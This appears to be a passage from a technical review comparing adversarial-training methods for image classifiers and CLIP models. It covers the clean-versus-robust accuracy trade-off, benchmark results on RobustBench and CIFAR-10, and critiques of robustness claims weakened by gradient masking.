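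Compared with IBD, however, B-MTARD gains 5.9 points of clean accuracy and loses 6.7 points of robustness. That is only slightly better than the trade-off Hou and Liu got under AutoAttack by halving the training budget. Much of B-MTARD's advantage over plain adversarial training may therefore come from its large robust teacher, which IBD also has. When Takahashi and colleagues added B-MTARD's balancing to joint distillation, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 86.8% and robust accuracy fell to 47.1%.

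## Adversarial training at the scale of image-text pre-training

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million web images and their captions instead of a fixed list of classes, so it can sort images into any classes that a user describes in words. Adversarial training on ImageNet makes CLIP more robust but lowers its clean accuracy on most other datasets. In *Double Visual Defense* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues instead trained a similar model adversarially from the start on web-scale data, and reported clean accuracy close to that of undefended models. This result is not strong support for the finite-data explanation of the trade-off, because their robust model was larger than the undefended ones and learned from different data.

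### How CLIP classifies

CLIP consists of two networks. One converts an image into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the other converts a text into an embedding of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of images with their captions and computes the cosine similarity s_ij between every image i and every caption j. The loss for image i is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

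where τ is a learned constant. A second term compares each caption with all the images in the same way. The loss is low when every image is much closer to its own caption than to the others.

CLIP can classify images without labelled examples of the classes, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a text such as "a photo of a dog" for each class, and CLIP picks the class whose text is most similar to the image. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that an attack at 2/255 reduced CLIP's average accuracy on 13 datasets from 73.1% on clean images to zero.

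### Fine-tuning on ImageNet

TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, fine-tunes CLIP's image network, meaning it trains the existing network a little further, on attacked ImageNet pictures. It leaves the text network unchanged. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, computed from the similarities between the image and the 1,000 class names. According to the survey *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), Mao and colleagues saw that ordinary adversarial training destroys the match between images and texts on which zero-shot classification depends.

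But TeCoA preserves that match only for ImageNet's own class names. Nothing in the loss keeps a picture of a particular car model close to the name of that model. Schlarmann and colleagues therefore proposed FARE, which uses neither labels nor texts. If φ is the network in training and φ₀ is the original one, FARE minimises

$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\|\varphi(z)-\varphi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

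so the embedding of every permitted perturbation z should stay close to the original embedding of the clean image x. The clean image is itself a permitted perturbation, so a loss of zero would leave all clean predictions unchanged. They also proved that a small loss can change the similarities only slightly. If the original embedding has length 10 and the new one is 0.1 away from it, no similarity to any text can change by more than 0.02.

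| Fine-tuning and budget | ImageNet, clean | 13 other datasets, clean | Same 13, attacked at 2/255 | Same 13, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

*Results from Schlarmann and colleagues for CLIP with ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer. The attacks are two of AutoAttack's four, with 100 steps each.*

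On datasets other than ImageNet, TeCoA at 4/255 lowers CLIP's clean accuracy by 18.9 points. Accuracy on car models falls from 77.9% to 37.9%, and on flower species from 79.2% to 38.4%. Accuracy doesn't fall on ImageNet, but the comparison is with the original CLIP, which never trained on ImageNet's labels and would also have gained accuracy from standard fine-tuning.

FARE with a budget of 4/255 has higher clean accuracy on the 13 datasets than TeCoA with a budget of 2/255, and higher robust accuracy against both attacks. It still loses 12 points of clean accuracy.

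Some of this loss may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from training on attacked images. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, point out that changing CLIP's weights harms its performance on other data even when the training images are clean. A CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet without attacks would separate the two effects, but the comparison doesn't include one.

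The results also depend on the training recipe. TeCoA originally used two PGD steps, a perturbation budget of 1/255 and ten epochs. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) credits Schlarmann and colleagues with finding that ten steps and two epochs work better. Two epochs of ImageNet take about 0.2% of the compute used to train the original CLIP.

### Changing only the first layers

In *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026), Nie, Zhang and colleagues looked for the part of a fine-tuned network that makes it robust. They replaced the original CLIP's layers with those of a FARE model, one after another from the input onwards. On Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects, replacing only the first layer raised accuracy under attack at 4/255 from zero to 55.0%. Replacing the attention module of the first block as well raised it to 80.7%, and the remaining layers added little.

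FARE's first layer weakens fine detail and strengthens coarse shapes. FARE's first attention module gives almost the same output for any image. Nie and colleagues compared the module's output for 500 random images with its output for a plain white image. The average cosine similarity was 0.95, compared with 0.37 in the original CLIP.

Replacing the deeper layers lowered both clean and robust accuracy on flower species, which weren't the target of the fine-tuning. Nie and colleagues conclude that these layers overfit to ImageNet and that it is better to leave them unchanged.

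Their method, R-Adapt, freezes all of CLIP's weights and makes two changes near the input. It blurs the image slightly, and it replaces the output h of the first attention module with

$$\hat h = \alpha A + \beta h$$

where A is a fixed set of numbers that doesn't depend on the image. The image still reaches the later layers through a connection that bypasses the module. The simplest version takes A from the original CLIP's response to a white picture and needs no training. Another takes it from a robust model such as FARE. A third, R-Adapt+, starts from the white picture and then adjusts A on 2,000 attacked images.

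| Model | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 69.8% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 49.6% | 48.2% |
| FARE | 56.2% | 52.8% |
| R-Adapt without training | 66.2% | 48.4% |
| R-Adapt with A from FARE | 64.5% | 55.6% |
| R-Adapt+ | 67.0% | 57.2% |

*Averages over 16 datasets, from Nie and colleagues.*

The clean accuracies are plausible because R-Adapt changes so little of the network, but the robust accuracies probably aren't. FARE loses only 3.4 points under attack here, but it lost 28.7 points at the same budget in Schlarmann and colleagues' tests. Raising the PGD attack budget from 1/255 to 4/255 lowers TeCoA's accuracy by just 0.3 points.

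Attacks built on the original CLIP and applied to the defended models would produce this pattern. Schlarmann and colleagues tested such transferred attacks on LLaVA, a chatbot that uses CLIP's image network to process images. With a FARE network, its captions scored 102.4 for quality on clean images and 105.3 on images made to fool the undefended version. When the attack targeted the FARE version directly, the score fell to 40.9. Nie and colleagues don't specify which model's gradients their attacks used.

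Other details also suggest that the reported robust accuracies are too high. Those labelled AutoAttack are identical to the accuracies for just one of its four attacks, and R-Adapt+ has a lower accuracy, 53.5%, under ordinary PGD. Blurring alone raises accuracy under attack on Caltech256 from zero to 57.5%, but an attacker who knows about the blur can include it in the gradient computation. Nie and colleagues also report 50.2% for TGA-ZSR, another fine-tuning method. Xing and colleagues tested their own version of TGA-ZSR and measured 37.9% accuracy under PGD at 1/255 but 0.07% under AutoAttack.

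If the attacks did target the original CLIP, the layer experiment has the same problem. Replacing the first layer could make an attack designed for the original layer fail without making the network robust. The evidence that changing deep layers harms clean accuracy is stronger, because measuring clean accuracy requires no attack. Independent tests would settle the question, but in March 2026 the *R-Adapt* project page on GitHub still listed the code as "coming soon".

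Merging weights is another option that takes little compute. It adds a mixture of the weight changes from standard and adversarial fine-tuning to the original CLIP model. *Tug-of-War No More* reports that simple merging produces a nearly linear tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy, and proposes weighting each change according to whether it helps both.

### Fine-tuning on captions

If fine-tuning on ImageNet harms CLIP because the dataset is too narrow, more varied images should help. Xing and colleagues tested this with AdvFLYP, which keeps CLIP's original training objective. They collected a million image-caption pairs from the web, attacked all the images in a batch together to raise the contrastive loss, and trained the image network to match the attacked images with their captions. The full version also penalises embeddings and predictions that move away from those of the clean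 image or the original CLIP.

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.0% | 0.1% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 32.2% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.0% |
| AdvFLYP without penalties | 54.3% | 34.9% |
| AdvFLYP with the embedding penalty only | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| Full AdvFLYP | 55.8% | 37.7% |

*Averages over 14 datasets for CLIP with the smaller ViT-B/32, from Xing and colleagues.*

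AdvFLYP beats TeCoA on both clean and robust accuracy, with slightly fewer training images. The benefit seems to come more from the data than from the objective. When Xing and colleagues used the contrastive loss on ImageNet with its class names, clean accuracy was 51.7% and robust accuracy 31.2%, about the same as TeCoA's. Replacing the class names with captions written by a language model helped, but less than using web data did.

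Full AdvFLYP also improved with more data. With 100,000 image-text pairs, it had 53.7% clean accuracy and 31.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. With one million pairs, these were 2.2 and 5.9 points higher, and the loss of clean accuracy fell from 8.4 points to 6.2.

Comparing two teams' results suggests that less varied data has the opposite effect. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, fine-tuned ViT-L/14 at 4/255 on COCO, a much smaller collection of everyday scenes. On the 11 datasets they share with Schlarmann and colleagues, TeCoA averages 54.6% clean accuracy after training on ImageNet but 40.4% after training on COCO. For FARE, the averages are 62.6% and 58.3%. Robust accuracy at 4/255 is also lower with COCO, by 14 points for TeCoA and 9 for FARE. Differences in the training recipes may explain part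 of these gaps.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose DAFT, which combines FARE's loss with a term that pulls attacked images towards their captions. Compared with FARE, DAFT gains 1.4 points of robust accuracy at 4/255 but loses 0.9 points of clean accuracy, so captions alone don't reduce the drop in clean accuracy.

### Adversarial training from the start

Wang, Xie and colleagues used far more data, training their model, ΔCLIP, on DataComp-1B, a collection of over a billion captioned web images. Half of the training captions were original and half were synthetic. They first trained the text network on clean data, then froze it. They trained the image network only on attacked images, with perturbations that raise the contrastive loss. They also added a loss term that trains the model to write captions, which improved both clean and robust performance in early experiments.

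To save compute, most of the training uses small images and short attacks:

| Stage | Image width (pixels) | PGD steps | Budget | Images processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

The total is more than 2,000 times the number of images FARE processes in two epochs of ImageNet. Training took about a week on a large TPU cluster.

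Wang, Xie and colleagues list results for 15 classification datasets, which have these averages:

| Model | Training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, L/14, 336 pixels | 400 million private pairs | 73.4% | 0.0% |
| OpenCLIP, L/14 | 400 million public pairs | 70.0% | Not reported |
| TeCoA at 4/255, L/14 | OpenAI's, then ImageNet | 50.5% | 25.0% |
| FARE at 4/255, L/14 | OpenAI's, then ImageNet | 56.4% | 23.8% |
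| ΔCLIP, H/14, 336 pixels | DataComp-1B | 71.2% | 54.6% |

*OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP.*

ΔCLIP has higher clean accuracy than OpenAI's model on eight datasets and lower on seven. It more than doubles the robust accuracy of the fine-tuned models. Robust accuracy was measured on only 1,000 images per dataset, but the resulting margin of error, about three points on each, is far too small to explain the lead. On ImageNet, for example, ΔCLIP has 60.0% and TeCoA 42.5%. The evaluation used only two of AutoAttack's attacks, the same two that Schlarmann and colleagues used, so the full set might lower the figures somewhat.

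Two datasets account for most of ΔCLIP's shortfall in clean accuracy relative to OpenAI's model. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool standard networks, ΔCLIP has 46.1% clean accuracy and OpenAI's model has 77.5%. The training data probably explain this gap, because undefended OpenCLIP reaches only 46.5%. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, adversarial training itself seems to cause the drop, because both undefended models have about 62%, while ΔCLIP has 37.8% and the fine-tuned models have 18–26%.

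The encoder also works well inside LLaVA. On VQAv2, a visual question-answering test, LLaVA answers 75.9% of questions correctly with ΔCLIP, 76.6% with OpenAI's network at the same image size, and 67.8% with FARE. Wang, Xie and colleagues then trained LLaVA itself on attacked images with a budget of 8/255. In their robustness tests, accuracy at 8/255 rose from 41.1% to 52.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 74.8% to 69.5%, so the trade-off reappeared in this second stage. The same training made LLaVA collapse when it used the original CLIP.

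### The missing undefended model

ΔCLIP's clean accuracy is close to that of undefended models with about half as many parameters in the image network. Those models also learned from fewer and different images, without synthetic captions or a captioning loss. All of these differences could raise ΔCLIP's clean accuracy and mask a loss caused by adversarial training. A fair test would train the same H/14 network on the same data without attacks, but Wang, Xie and colleagues don't report one.

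ΔCLIP can be partly compared with an undefended L/14 network trained on DataComp-1B, which reached 79.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet in the DataComp paper. ΔCLIP reaches 74.8%, which is 4.4 points lower, even though the L/14 is a smaller model. The L/14 processed about twice as many images, but an undefended H/14 would probably do better still. Adversarial training at this scale therefore still appears to reduce ImageNet accuracy by at least four points.

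The budget matters when comparing this with other results. AdvFLYP's loss of 6.2 points is large for a method trained at 1/255, since Hou and Liu's CIFAR-10 network lost less than one point at that budget. AdvFLYP also has only 4% accuracy against an attack at 4/255. ΔCLIP was trained at 4/255 and finally at 8/255, but its classification tests only go up to 4/255.

At 4/255, ΔCLIP is comparable to the best networks trained on ImageNet labels, even though it was trained without any labelled ImageNet images. Its clean accuracy is 1.5 points lower than that of Huang and colleagues' best ConvNeXt-B, and its robust accuracy is 3.6 points higher, though measured with a weaker test. Unlike TeCoA and FARE, ΔCLIP also stays accurate on most other datasets.

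These results fit the view that varied data reduces the trade-off. The AdvFLYP experiments support it more directly because they change little besides the amount of data. But fine-tuning experiments partly measure how much CLIP forgets, and more varied images would reduce forgetting even if robustness lowered clean accuracy just as much. For training from scratch, nobody has yet published matching clean-accuracy curves for training with and without attacks, which would show whether the gap closes as the amount of data grows.

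## How the methods compare under the same tests

CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is the only setting in which researchers have run AutoAttack on most of these methods. RobustBench listed 98 robust models for this setting in April 2026, the newest from 2024, and Bunzel counted the same number in July. The first ten rows of the table below come from RobustBench and the last four from papers.

| Method | Network | Extra images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Operations per image (billions) |
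|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | WideResNet-28-10 | None | 94.8 | 0.0 | 10 |
| Plain adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.1 | 44.0 | 13 |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.9 | 53.1 | 13 |
| Robust self-training | WideResNet-28-10 | 500,000 collected | 89.7 | 59.5 | 10 |
| Generated images | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million generated | 92.4 | 67.3 | 10 |
| Generated images | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.7 | 73.7 | 107 |
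| MMA | WideResNet-28-4 | None | 84.4 | 41.4 | 2 |
| Friendly adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.5 | 53.5 | 13 |
| Adaptive smoothing | ResNet-152 and WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated, ImageNet-21k | 95.2 | 68.1 | Over 108 |
| MixedNUTS | ResNet-152 and WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated, ImageNet-21k | 95.2 | 70.1 (69.7) | 151 |
| Generated images | ViT-L/2 | 50 million generated | 95.8 | 75.0 | About 160 |
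| Adversarial training with mixup | ResNet-18 | None | 86.5 | 41.3 | 1 |
| Fakorede and colleagues' per-image budgets | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 86.8 | 54.2 | 13 |
| Robust Alignment | WideResNet-28-10 | None | 87.5 | 51.8 | 10 |

*Accuracies in per cent. The figure in brackets comes from a stronger attack. Most operation counts are estimates from the size of the network.*

ViT-L/2, a single adversarially trained transformer, has the highest clean and robust accuracy in the table, though only its developers have tested it. The two combined classifiers come close to its clean accuracy but are less robust. No robust model in the table trained without extra images has more than 87.5% clean accuracy. Friendly adversarial training is within half a percentage point of TRADES on both measures.

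Balaji and colleagues' per-image budgets, customised adversarial training and adversarial vertex mixup have no AutoAttack results. The mixup row exists only because Lau and colleagues re-tested the method. ΔCLIP has been tested against only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, and only at budgets up to 4/255.

### Published defences after a re-test

Croce and Hein's 2020 tests show how far a published figure can be from the AutoAttack one:

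| Defence | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | AutoAttack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust self-training | 89.7 | 62.5 | 59.5 | 3.0 |
| Plain adversarial training | 87.1 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 3.0 |
| MMA | 84.4 | 47.2 | 41.4 | 5.7 |
| Feature Scatter | 90.0 | 60.6 | 36.6 | 24.0 |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 90.3 | 68.7 | 36.5 | 32.3 |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 91.5 | 57.2 | 34.2 | 23.0 |
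| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.8 | 66.9 | 26.9 | 40.0 |

*CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in per cent. Adversarial interpolation training is a different method from Lamb and colleagues' interpolated adversarial training.*

The models with the highest clean accuracy lost the most robust accuracy. Nine of the 25 models at this budget had a clean accuracy above 89%. All of them except robust self-training lost at least 15 points of robust accuracy, and those eight lost 28 on average. The remaining sixteen models lost less than four points on average, and none lost more than 12.

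The last four defences in the table had looked robust mainly because of the loss function used to attack them. Their accuracy was between 57% and 71% when AutoAttack ran PGD on the cross-entropy loss, but only 30% to 38% when it ran PGD on a loss based on differences between scores. The same switch lowered the accuracy of robust self-training by only two points. It lowered MMA's accuracy by eight points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but MMA's result for the ℓ2 setting was almost the same as reported, at 66.1% compared with 66.2%.

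Training with a smaller perturbation budget would probably have done at least as well as these defences. When Hou and Liu halved the budget, their network lost 1.3 points of AutoAttack accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it gained. At that rate, Mądry and colleagues' model would keep about 40% robust accuracy at the clean accuracy of adversarial interpolation training, which has 36.5% robust accuracy. At the clean accuracy of sensible adversarial learning, it would keep about 38%, compared with that defence's 34.2%.

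GAIRAT, which gives more weight to images near the decision boundary, came out after these tests. Its RobustBench entry was trained with extra images and has 89.4% clean accuracy and 59.6% under AutoAttack, nearly the same as robust self-training without GAIRAT on the same network (89.7% and 59.5%). Wang, Ye and colleagues list GAIRAT without extra images at 78.7% and 37.7% on a PreActResNet-18, well below plain adversarial training on similar networks.

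High clean accuracy alone no longer suggests that a model has poor robustness. Of the 98 models on RobustBench, 27 have a clean accuracy above 90%, and 21 of these have a robust accuracy above 56%. All 21 were trained with extra images, real or generated. The other six used none, and their robust accuracy is below 37%. Among models with no extra images and at least 40% robust accuracy, the highest clean accuracy is 88.7%, from a WideResNet-34-10 in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) that has 57.8% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

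### When AutoAttack overestimates robustness

AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, so a new defence can withstand it by chance or because the defence's developers adapted to it. RobustBench therefore invites outside researchers to submit stronger attacks. It lists the lowest robust accuracy found for each model beside the AutoAttack figure, and the difference between the two matters for the top-ranked models.

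Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, proposed a change to already-trained robust models that takes little compute. The method runs the training set through the network once and records the mean and standard deviation of each channel of internal features. Before every activation function, it then inserts a step that replaces any value close to its channel's mean with the mean itself. If a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0.2 standard deviations, a value of 2.15 becomes 2 and a value of 2.5 stays the same. Amini and colleagues argue that these small variations carry little information about the image but that an attacker can exploit them.

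Clean accuracy hardly changed, and AutoAttack accuracy rose by up to 2.6 points. A real gain of this kind would help with clean accuracy too, since a developer could exchange some of the extra robustness for it by lowering β. But the inserted step has a gradient of zero near the mean, which is a form of gradient masking. An adapted attack runs the network as it is but uses a smooth approximation of the step to compute gradients. The results on RobustBench are:

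| Dataset and network | Original model | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

*Robust accuracy at 8/255, in per cent. RaWideResNet is a modified WideResNet.*

All three models are slightly less robust with MeanSparse than without it. Bunzel calls the first MeanSparse version the most robust model on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%, but by the best known figure it is less robust than the model it modifies.

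Amini and colleagues acknowledged the masking and tested a ResNet-18 with their own adaptive attack, which penalised perturbations that the inserted step would block. The attack lowered accuracy only from 53.9% to 53.6%, still above the original network's 51.6%. It may have had so little effect because, as they describe it, it computes its gradients through the masking step. AutoAttack's warning wouldn't have revealed the masking either, because the gradient-free Square Attack left 60.3% accuracy on this network, more than the 50.4% that the gradient-based attacks left.

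Adding a neural ODE block (a layer that solves a differential equation) also seemed to raise a WideResNet-70-16's accuracy under AutoAttack, from 66.6% to 71.3%. But the modified network's accuracy fell to 64.2% when it was tested on perturbations made by attacking the original network.

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, proposes replacing a robust network's final layer with one that measures the distance from an image's features to a typical example of each class. These typical examples depend partly on the network's own predictions, so a tiny change to the image can shift them abruptly and mislead an attack. Wang therefore also attacks several substitute models, including the original network, and reports a gain in robustness under this test. The leaderboard doesn't yet include an outside check of this result.

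### Equal data and equal architecture

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal and colleagues (2020) trained WideResNets of twelve sizes with and without 500,000 extra collected images. They measured robust accuracy at 8/255 with AutoAttack's two versions of PGD followed by MultiTargeted. The extra images raised clean accuracy by 4.7 to 6.1 points and robust accuracy by 7.3 to 8.5 points, depending on the network. Network size had a smaller effect, since without the extra images a network with about seven times as many parameters as the WideResNet-28-10 scored only 2.4 points higher on each measure.

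RobustBench has enough WideResNet-28-10 models to compare methods on one network with similar data:

| Method | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust self-training | Collected | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| GAIRAT | Collected | 89.4 | 59.6 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | Collected | 88.3 | 60.0 |
| Gowal and colleagues' combined recipe (2020) | Collected | 89.5 | 62.8 |
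| CutMix with weight averaging | 1 million generated | 87.3 | 60.7 |
| Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) | 1 million generated | 88.2 | 61.0 |
| Pang and colleagues' redefined robust error | 1 million generated | 88.6 | 61.0 |

*Best known robust accuracy at 8/255, in per cent.*

With roughly the same data, a new loss function changes clean accuracy by about one percentage point, while better training images change it more. Wang, Pang and colleagues trained the same network with a million images from a newer diffusion model and reached 91.1% clean and 63.4% robust accuracy.

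A comparison with standard training should also give both models the same training images. At 8/255, only robust self-training has been tested this way. Raghunathan and colleagues found that its clean accuracy was still 4.6 points lower when the standard model also learned from the extra images. Nobody has published a matching standard model for generated images, and the available baselines vary: an undefended WideResNet-28-10 has a clean accuracy of 94.8% on RobustBench, 95.4% in Hou and Liu's tests and 96.0% in Bunzel's comparison. The most accurate robust model with this architecture, from *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), has 93.7% clean and 63.9% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is therefore 1.1 to 2.3 points below that of standard models trained without its ten million generated images.

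Matching a robust model to a baseline with the same architecture is harder when the model combines classifiers. In Bunzel's data, the smallest clean-accuracy gap between a robust CIFAR-10 model and its architecture's baseline at 8/255 is 0.11 points. That gap seems to be between adaptive smoothing, at 95.23%, and a small WideResNet, at 95.34%. But adaptive smoothing contains a standard network that has 98.5% clean accuracy on its own, 3.3 points higher than the combined model.

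### Comparison with simple changes to training

Anyone can gain clean accuracy by weakening adversarial training, so a new method has to offer a better exchange. The first four rows below are simple changes of this kind:

| Change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Training budget of 4/255 instead of 8/255 | +4.5 | −6.0 |
| Four PGD steps in training instead of ten | +3.1 | −2.9 |
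| Training attack on the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of the cross-entropy | +3.4 | −2.3 |
| TRADES with β = 2 instead of 5 | +1.4 | −1.0 |
| Mixup | +2.3 | −3.4 |
| Friendly adversarial training | +3.1 | −1.0 |
| Robust Alignment | Under +0.1 | +0.8 |
| Adaptive smoothing | +1.9 | −2.6 |
| MixedNUTS | +1.9 | −1.4 |
| 500,000 collected images | +6.1 | +7.6 |
| 1 million generated images | +6.6 | +9.0 |

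*Changes in percentage points on CIFAR-10, each against the same team's baseline, under AutoAttack or a similar set of attacks. Mixup and friendly adversarial training used a ResNet-18. The β comparison used a million generated images.*

Only the extra images clearly raise both clean accuracy and robustness. Mixup loses more robustness for each point of clean accuracy gained than any of the four simple changes. MixedNUTS does about as well as lowering β, though its trade-off between the two is far better on CIFAR-100. Friendly adversarial training looks good in this comparison, but its leaderboard model has no such advantage over TRADES.

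The second and third rows come from *Uncovering the Limits*. Training with four PGD steps also takes less compute, which makes it an especially hard baseline to beat for methods that need additional attacks. The trade-off is worse with extra data, however. With 500,000 collected images, using four steps raised clean accuracy by only 0.9 points and still lowered robustness by 2.9 points. These figures are also somewhat noisy, since clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 points when Gowal and colleagues trained their baseline ten times.

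They also tested larger training budgets and concluded that tuning the budget improves robustness only marginally. Raising it from 8/255 to 9.6/255 increased robust accuracy from 50.8% to 51.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 84.9% to 83.6%. This roughly matched TRADES, which had 82.7% clean and 51.9% robust accuracy. With the collected images, the larger budget added 0.4 points of robust accuracy, and TRADES stayed 0.7 points ahead. They didn't test smaller budgets, which could recover clean accuracy.

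### Which methods combine well

With the collected images, Gowal and colleagues measured the robustness gain from each of five changes to a WideResNet-28-10: TRADES (1.0 points), weight averaging (0.7), a smoother activation function (1.1), more pseudo-labelled images in each batch (about 1.0) and a better selection of those images (0.7). These gains sum to about 4.6 points. The combined recipe improved robustness by 4.4 points but lowered clean accuracy by 1.5.

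Methods that mainly prevent overfitting help less when extra images are added, because the images also prevent overfitting. Weight averaging added 1.4 points of robustness without the collected images and half that with them. On RobustBench, the benefit shrinks more for adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training. Without extra images, it is 3.1 points more robust than TRADES on the same network, but with them it is only 0.5 points more robust than robust self-training and has 1.4 points less clean accuracy. The gains from CutMix and diffusion-model features also shrink when the training set includes generated images.

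HAT seems to keep more of its benefit when training includes generated images. On a PreActResNet-18 with a million generated images, it reaches 86.9% clean and 57.1% robust accuracy, compared with 83.5% and 56.7% for CutMix with weight averaging. Part of this lead is probably because CutMix lowers the clean accuracy of small networks. Combining two classifiers also works with generated images, because the second network corrects mistakes that remain after training. Nobody has yet published a test of Balaji and colleagues' per-image budgets or Robust Alignment with generated images.

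### Data, training and running costs

Robust self-training takes little computation once someone has collected suitable images. On 32 of Google's TPU cores, Gowal and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to train a WideResNet-28-10 without the extra images and two hours with them. The best results with generated images took far more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues' WideResNet-94-16 processed 500 million images, 50 times as many as the basic run, and each image takes about ten times as much computation, so the total is roughly 500 times higher. Their 300 million different images would fill about 0.9 terabytes uncompressed, and a diffusion model has to generate them first.

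Mixup adds almost nothing to training time, while per-image budgets and Robust Alignment usually need extra attacks on each image. None of these methods makes the finished classifier slower.

MixedNUTS uses about 15 times as many operations per prediction as the WideResNet-28-10 trained on 20 million generated images, and it scores 2.8 points higher on clean accuracy and 2.4 points higher on robustness. ViT-L/2 needs about as much computation to run as MixedNUTS and scores higher on both measures, but a developer who already has a robust network can add MixedNUTS to it in a few hours.
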